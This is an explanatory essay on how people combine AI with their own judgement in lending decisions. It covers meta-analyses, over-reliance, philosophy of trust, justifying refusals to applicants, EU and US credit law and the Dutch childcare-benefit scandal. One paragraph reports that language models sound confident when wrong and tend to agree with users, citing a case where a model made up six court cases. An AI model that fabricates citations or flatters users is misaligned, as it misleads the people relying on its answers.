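The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that compare people, AI and the two combined. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from an almost entirely different set of studies. Both reviews use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A positive figure means the combination did better.

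| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Comparisons that also tested AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. A lender that compares officers who use the program with officers who don't could therefore report an improvement without noticing that the program did better by itself.

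The averages hide a lot of variation. In the 2024 review, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), and worse than the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

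| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If the errors were independent, people who always knew whom to follow would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. On that assumption, the people classifying birds got most of the available benefit, while those judging reviews would have done better to accept all the AI's answers.

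There are several reasons not to treat the negative averages as a general rule. Comparing a team with whichever member scored better alone slightly favours that member, because some of its lead will be luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 review, AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some teams also beat both of their members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better alternative without that collaboration, which scored 0.484.

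Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having both make the same decision. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The lender could have the program estimate the risk of default while an officer checks that the documents are real.

### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

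People can rely on algorithms too little or too much. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is an error. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) cites both. The results can be compatible, since someone may prefer an algorithm until she sees it fail. If a lender's officers see only the failed loans approved by a program, and not the thousands that were repaid, the lender should expect algorithm aversion.

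A language model used as the reviewer isn't necessarily neutral. When researchers asked several models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms, every model rated the humans higher, by an average of 5 to 31 points, according to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026).

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, are more worried about people who accept too much. They argue that language models make this more likely because they write fluently, sound confident even when wrong, and tend to agree with the user. In one example, lawyers submitted a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up. Ibrahim and colleagues also had three language models classify 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the number involving over-reliance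 rose between 2015 and 2025 as the use of AI spread. This count can't show how often people over-rely on AI, because cases where users never discover that they accepted bad advice go unreported.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Designers often add explanations or confidence levels to help people decide when to accept advice. In the 2024 review, neither made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe this result as exploratory and say it doesn't establish a cause.

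The record may be weak partly because participants rarely had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, participants did about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

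When people got explanations but no feedback, people and the system together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the margin of error included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. An explanation may sound convincing whether or not the advice is good, and feedback lets people learn which explanations deserve attention. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

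Lending is a bad setting for this kind of learning, because a loan can take years to go wrong and a refusal brings no feedback. The lender could train its officers on old files instead. An officer would make her own judgement, see the program's advice and explanation, make a final choice, then learn whether the borrower repaid.

A lender should also test whether explanations or other aids help its own staff rely on the system appropriately. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly. Such aids improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they may not show how experienced loan officers would respond.

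### When a biased tool meets a human bias

People often give too little weight to how common something is, a mistake called base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested how this mistake interacts with a biased AI tool. The 46 participants saw lists of symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. For each case, participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

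Each participant did 60 cases with each of two AI tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. The researchers selected the cases so that each tool was right exactly half the time, which let them test the effect of the kind of error separately from the number of errors.

Participants whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice from the balanced tool 55% of the time on average, but from the biased tool only 12% of the time. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, participants kept their answer 75% of the time with the biased tool, compared with 58% with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues think some participants noticed the tool's bias and stopped following its advice, even when it was right.

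The bias still affected participants. Advice from the balanced tool reduced the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the biased tool raised them by more than half. Participants using the biased tool also became more likely over time to choose dengue in their first answers, before seeing any advice on the case.

The study is small, and most lenders wouldn't accept a tool that is wrong half the time. The cases also came from artificial data with equal numbers of each disease, so dengue's real rarity was a poor guide to the right answers in the test. But the result suggests a danger for a lender whose program learned from recession data and predicts too many defaults. Its officers might ignore the program's correct warnings and still become too pessimistic. Their first judgements would then no longer be an independent check on the program, and the lender would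 have to compare them with the judgements of officers who don't use it.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Philosophers disagree about whether loan officers could trust the program as well as rely on it.

Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that AI systems cannot be trusted. He divides theories of trust into three groups. On rational accounts, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need. On affective accounts, they must also act out of goodwill and be moved by the fact that you are counting on them. On normative accounts, they must have a commitment to you and be open to blame if they break it. AI systems can meet only the rational standard, which Ryan considers reliance rather than trust. He gives the example of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal penalties, so his staff can predict how he will behave but have no reason to trust him.

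One objection is that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-kept car and distrust a neighbour's old one. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics of an opposing theory, argues that any account that limits trust to beings capable of betrayal has to explain why so many people are mistaken about their own attitudes. Ryan could answer that "trust" in these sentences just means reliance, so usage alone doesn't settle the matter.

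The opposing theory, by Simion and Kelp, treats trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. As *Beyond the algorithm* describes it, an AI system's obligations come from what its designers built it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. A lending program could then be trustworthy without any goodwill. But designers may build a system for a bad purpose. A program designed to find people who will accept unfair terms might meet its obligations perfectly, and borrowers would still be foolish to depend on it.

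Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational … Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, takes a position in between. He agrees with Ryan that a good track record isn't enough. Suppose Jack has always done a task when Jill asked, but only because he felt like it. He may not feel like it tomorrow, so Jill needs to be able to hold him responsible. Buechner argues that no artificial agent can understand that it is responsible for anything, because it has no self. But people trust airline mechanics they will never meet, and a ticket machine can stand in for the airline's staff, so someone who trusts the machine is really trusting the people who run it.

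Once the machine malfunctions, it no longer stands in for anyone, and trusting it isn't rational. This rule is easy to apply to a ticket machine with a blank screen, but much harder to apply to a lending program that produces normal-looking recommendations from a faulty estimate, because an applicant can't see that anything is wrong.

Ryan had already criticised an earlier version of this view, by Buechner and Tavani. He thinks eBay's customers trust the company and rely on its software, however closely the two are connected. The two views differ little in practice, because both place the trust in people. Buechner's more ambitious claim, that no machine could ever have a self, is harder to accept on the evidence he gives. He leaves the main argument for it to a separate book, and elsewhere in the article says we might never know whether digital agents can be conscious.

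*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as the belief that it will keep to a particular contract, which must state explicitly how the system is expected to behave in a given context. A lender can use this definition without settling the questions above. For the invented program, the contract might be that among salaried applicants it puts below a 10% risk of default, the default rate over the full term will be within two percentage points of its average estimate. An officer could trust the program to keep that contract and still distrust its estimates for self-employed applicants.

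Trust in this sense is warranted only if the system's actual trustworthiness produces it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses the same idea to define warranted and unwarranted forms of both trust and distrust. An officer who trusts a good program because she likes its interface has unwarranted trust, since she would trust a bad program with the same interface just as much.

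The choice of words still matters for responsibility. Ryan worries that calling a system trustworthy lets its makers shift the blame for harm onto it. A carmaker, for example, could deny responsibility for a crash by saying that the car made its own decision. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it, because they are the ones accountable. A lender that writes a contract for its program should therefore also name the manager who answers for it if the default rate turns out higher.

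Asking people to trust an organisation can also make them withdraw if they already doubt that they have good reason to trust it. *Before and beyond trust* gives the example of care.data, an English scheme for sharing patients' records. The lender would do better to show its officers how often the program has been wrong on each kind of file, and let them decide how much to depend on it.

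## Justifying a decision to the person it affects

The invented lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 10%. Suppose 100 people apply, each with a risk of 12%. If the lender approved them all, 88 would repay and bring in 88,000, while 12 would default and cost 108,000. Refusing them all saves the lender 20,000 but denies loans to 88 people who would have repaid. The lender saves about 227 for each of those 88 people.

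A lending policy can be the best one on average and still leave a rejected applicant without an answer when she asks why she was refused. Suppose one of the 100 insists that she would have repaid. She is probably right, but the lender knows nothing that distinguishes her from the other 99, and she gets no share of the 20,000.

### Pointing to the policy's results

The lender could reply that it needs some rule and that every rule leads to some mistakes. Nobody can say in advance which 12 of the 100 will default. If the lender approved them all, either its owners would lose 20,000 or other borrowers would pay more to cover the loss. Someone who didn't yet know which side of the cut-off she would fall on might well choose this rule, because it keeps loans cheap for most people.

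This defence covers only the options the lender compared. If a higher charge raised its gain on a repaid loan from 1,000 to 1,250, lending to the whole group would earn 20 per loan on average, provided the charge didn't cause more defaults. A cheap check might also have separated the safer applicants from the riskier ones. A lender that never looked into either possibility can't claim that refusing everyone had the best results.

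A deeper objection is that other people's gains don't compensate her. The American philosopher John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, which he thought treats a society as if it were one person weighing their own gains and losses. The lender can include the harm to her in its objective, but if the objective is a sum, enough small savings for other people will still outweigh that harm.

### Pointing to a fair and reliable procedure

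Rawls also discussed procedures that aim at the right result but can't guarantee it. His example was the criminal trial, which can convict an innocent person even when everyone follows the rules. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, apply his ideas about procedural justice to algorithms. They argue that if a model pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and its owner uses it consistently, then all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. On this view, the applicant who would have repaid was unlucky but did not suffer an injustice.

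The argument requires people to be able to judge an algorithm's goals and how well it achieves them. Loi and colleagues therefore want owners to publish what an algorithm is for, how far it achieves that, and how they measured it. They call this "design publicity". The lender would publish its cut-off and the reasons for it, the default rate among approved borrowers, and an estimate of how many good applicants it refuses. Loi and colleagues criticise relying on counterfactual explanations instead. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job longer doesn't show that time in a job is a proper ground for refusing anyone. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu similarly argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if they can't readily understand it.

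The condition of consistent use is hard for a language model to meet. If a model rejects a loan application in 27 of 30 runs, it will sometimes approve an identical one. That fails the usual test of procedural fairness, which Muralidharan and Savulescu describe as treating relevantly similar cases alike.

Even a perfectly consistent program can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose that the lender's risk estimates are exactly right for two groups of 100 applicants:

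| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, at a 5% risk | 80 | 40 |
| Refused, at a 20% risk | 20 | 60 |
| Would repay | 92 | 86 |
| Would repay, but refused | 16 | 48 |
| Share of good applicants refused | 17% | 56% |

The program applies the same cut-off to everyone, and a 20% risk means the same thing in both groups. Yet a good applicant in group B is more than three times as likely to be turned away. The lender could narrow the gap by using different cut-offs or by collecting better information about group B, and it would have to defend whichever it chose. Publishing the figures lets people argue about this but doesn't settle who is right.

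Nor does a good overall record help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payments.

### Giving reasons that she can contest

The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argued in 2021 that high-stakes systems should be justifiable and contestable as well as explainable. In their account, a justification needs a norm independent of the system and evidence that the decision meets it. "The model scored you above the limit" provides neither. To challenge a decision, the person affected names a norm and offers evidence that the decision breaks it.

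She might show that the missed payments aren't hers, or argue that the 10% limit doesn't account for the harm of a wrongful refusal. She might also point to a law against using nationality and show that changing the nationality on a copy of her file changes the result. Advice to stay in her job for another two years doesn't help her make any of these challenges, because it assumes that the refusal was correct and only explains how to get a different answer later.

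To make such a challenge, she has to know the reasons for the rule. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) makes this point by distinguishing transparency of the system from transparency of its rationale. Alfrink and colleagues would also let people intervene while a system is being designed. Borrowers' representatives could then dispute the 10% limit before the program refused anyone.

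Letting applicants contest decisions can correct errors that averages hide, and it treats them as people to whom the lender owes an answer. But it favours those with time, confidence and paperwork. Suppose that 10 of the 100 refusals rest on mistakes in the file and that three of those people appeal and win. The other seven, with equally good cases, still have no loan. Whenever an appeal succeeds, the lender can reduce this unfairness by searching its other files for the same kind of mistake.

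For most of the 88, an appeal on the facts should fail, because the file is accurate and the program followed its rule. The lender should not tell these people that they would have defaulted. It can honestly say that it couldn't distinguish them from the 12 at a reasonable cost, that it applied a published rule to everyone, and that they had a real chance to show that the rule or the file was wrong. Any of these claims could be false, so the lender needs evidence for each.

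### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Its recitals give the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

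A company might try to avoid these duties by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision. The EU Court of Justice largely prevented this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If the invented lender bought its estimates from an agency and followed them closely, the agency would have these duties to the applicant as well.

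In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court said what the "meaningful information" must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy. The credit company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she deserved a better explanation, but the company added nothing and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

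The EU court held that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, and the company could not refuse to explain because the process was complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule in favour of trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

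The invented lender could probably comply by telling the applicant which facts it used, that they put her at 12% against a limit of 10%, and that a longer time in her job would have brought her to 6%. The judgment links the explanation to her right to contest the decision, but it doesn't require the lender to show that 10% is a good limit. Design publicity requires the lender to do more to justify the limit.

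Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions a person makes using the output of certain high-risk systems, so the right still applies when a loan officer approves or rejects the application. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

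It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 already applies. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems, but an amendment in force since July has moved it to 2 December 2027. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes made by the amendment, and none mentions Article 86. The article is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in that chapter. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a lender would be wise to act as if the right already applies.

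### What US law requires

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must include the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

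The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious. "Age of automobile" is one of its examples. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

The commentary also accepts more than one method of picking the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. In an invented scoring system, the two methods can disagree:

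| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 32 |
| Time in job | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Debts | 15 | 18 | 20 |

The refused applicant falls furthest short on time in her job, by 8 points, when compared with those who just passed, but on income, by 12 points, when compared with everyone. Both rankings are accurate, but she would check a different part of her file for mistakes depending on which one she was given.

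Federal policy on opaque models has changed more than the rule itself. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders may not use algorithms that are too complex for the lenders to give accurate reasons. The agency withdrew the circular and dozens of other guidance documents on 12 May 2025, in a Federal Register notice (2025) that also announced less enforcement. But the circular only interpreted the rule, which has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't identify its real reasons still can't comply.

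Another change limits what an applicant can do with the reasons she is given. Burlingham (2026), in *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections*, reports that since 21 July the CFPB's rules no longer recognise liability under the Act for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy falls more heavily on a protected group. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her, and that this mostly excludes people of one race, has therefore lost one way to contest the decision. Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from 1 January 2027 to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

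### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the model disproportionately flagged people with a migration background.

The officials could see that an application had a high score but not why. When parents tried to challenge decisions, officials said they couldn't access the model's inputs, and some reportedly defended a decision "because the algorithm said so". Parents who couldn't document a small part of their own contribution to the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach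 until October 2019. Some families went bankrupt or broke up, and authorities took some of their children into foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The model caused only part of this harm. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies, and officials and judges applied the repayment rule. But it helps to ask which parts of the process the authority could have defended to a parent.

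Using a model to decide which applications to check first is defensible in principle. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of flagged applications contain an error, compared with 5% of all applications. Checking the flagged ones first finds more errors for the same work, and a quick, polite check is a small burden on an honest family. But the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using nationality to decide which applications to check was unlawful and discriminatory, and a gain in accuracy would not have changed that.

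No model could have justified going from a high score to a severe penalty. In the invented figures, 80 of every 100 flagged families have done nothing wrong, and some of the other 20 have made an honest mistake. A high score is a reason to look at a file. Treating it as evidence of guilt turned a small burden on families into a ruinous one, although the probabilities had not changed. Because nobody could tell the parents why they got their scores, they couldn't show that the suspicion was mistaken. The human reviewers might have caught the error, but they had no more information than the parents did.

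### A record of the decision

An organisation can prepare its answer before anyone asks by writing down each part of the decision and who is responsible for it. For the invented lending program, the record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Lend on standard terms, or refuse. The lender has not yet assessed higher charges, smaller loans or guarantors. The head of lending will report on them by March. |
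| Probabilities | Risk of default over the full term, estimated from income, debts, time in job and past borrowing. The program does not use nationality or postcode. |
| Objective | Repayment +1,000, default −9,000, refusal 0, so the cut-off is 10%. Harm to applicants counts as zero. The directors approved these values and answer for them. |
| Limits | Salaried applicants only. Automatic refusals stop if a large local employer closes, or if defaults differ from the forecast by more than two percentage points. |
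| Tests | In a trial, the lender approved 1,200 applicants whom the program put at about 12%, and 144 defaulted. Changing the name or the order of documents on copied files changed no decisions. |
| Human role | No review before a refusal, because the lender has not yet measured whether its officers improve on the program. An officer decides every appeal and can approve the loan. |
| Appeal | The applicant receives her data, the main reasons and the cut-off. She can correct a fact, add evidence or challenge the rule. Challenges to the rule go to the directors. A successful appeal triggers a search for the same error in other files. |

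With 144 defaults among 1,200 borrowers, the true rate probably lies between about 10.2% and 13.8%, which is just enough to show that it is above the cut-off. A trial with 12 defaults among 100 borrowers would have given a range of roughly 6% to 18%, too wide to show this. The larger trial cost 240,000, an average loss of 200 per loan. A lender that won't pay for a trial on this scale should describe its estimate for this group as uncertain.

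The weakest entry in the record is the objective. It shows the woman at 12% that the lender gave no weight to the harm a wrongful refusal would do her, although a modest weight would have got her the loan. The directors may have a good reason for leaving the weight at zero, but the record doesn't give one, and she is entitled to ask for it.

The lender should keep the version of the record in force on the day of each refusal. An appeal may arrive months later, after the model or the cut-off has changed, and the officer hearing it has to judge the decision the lender actually made.
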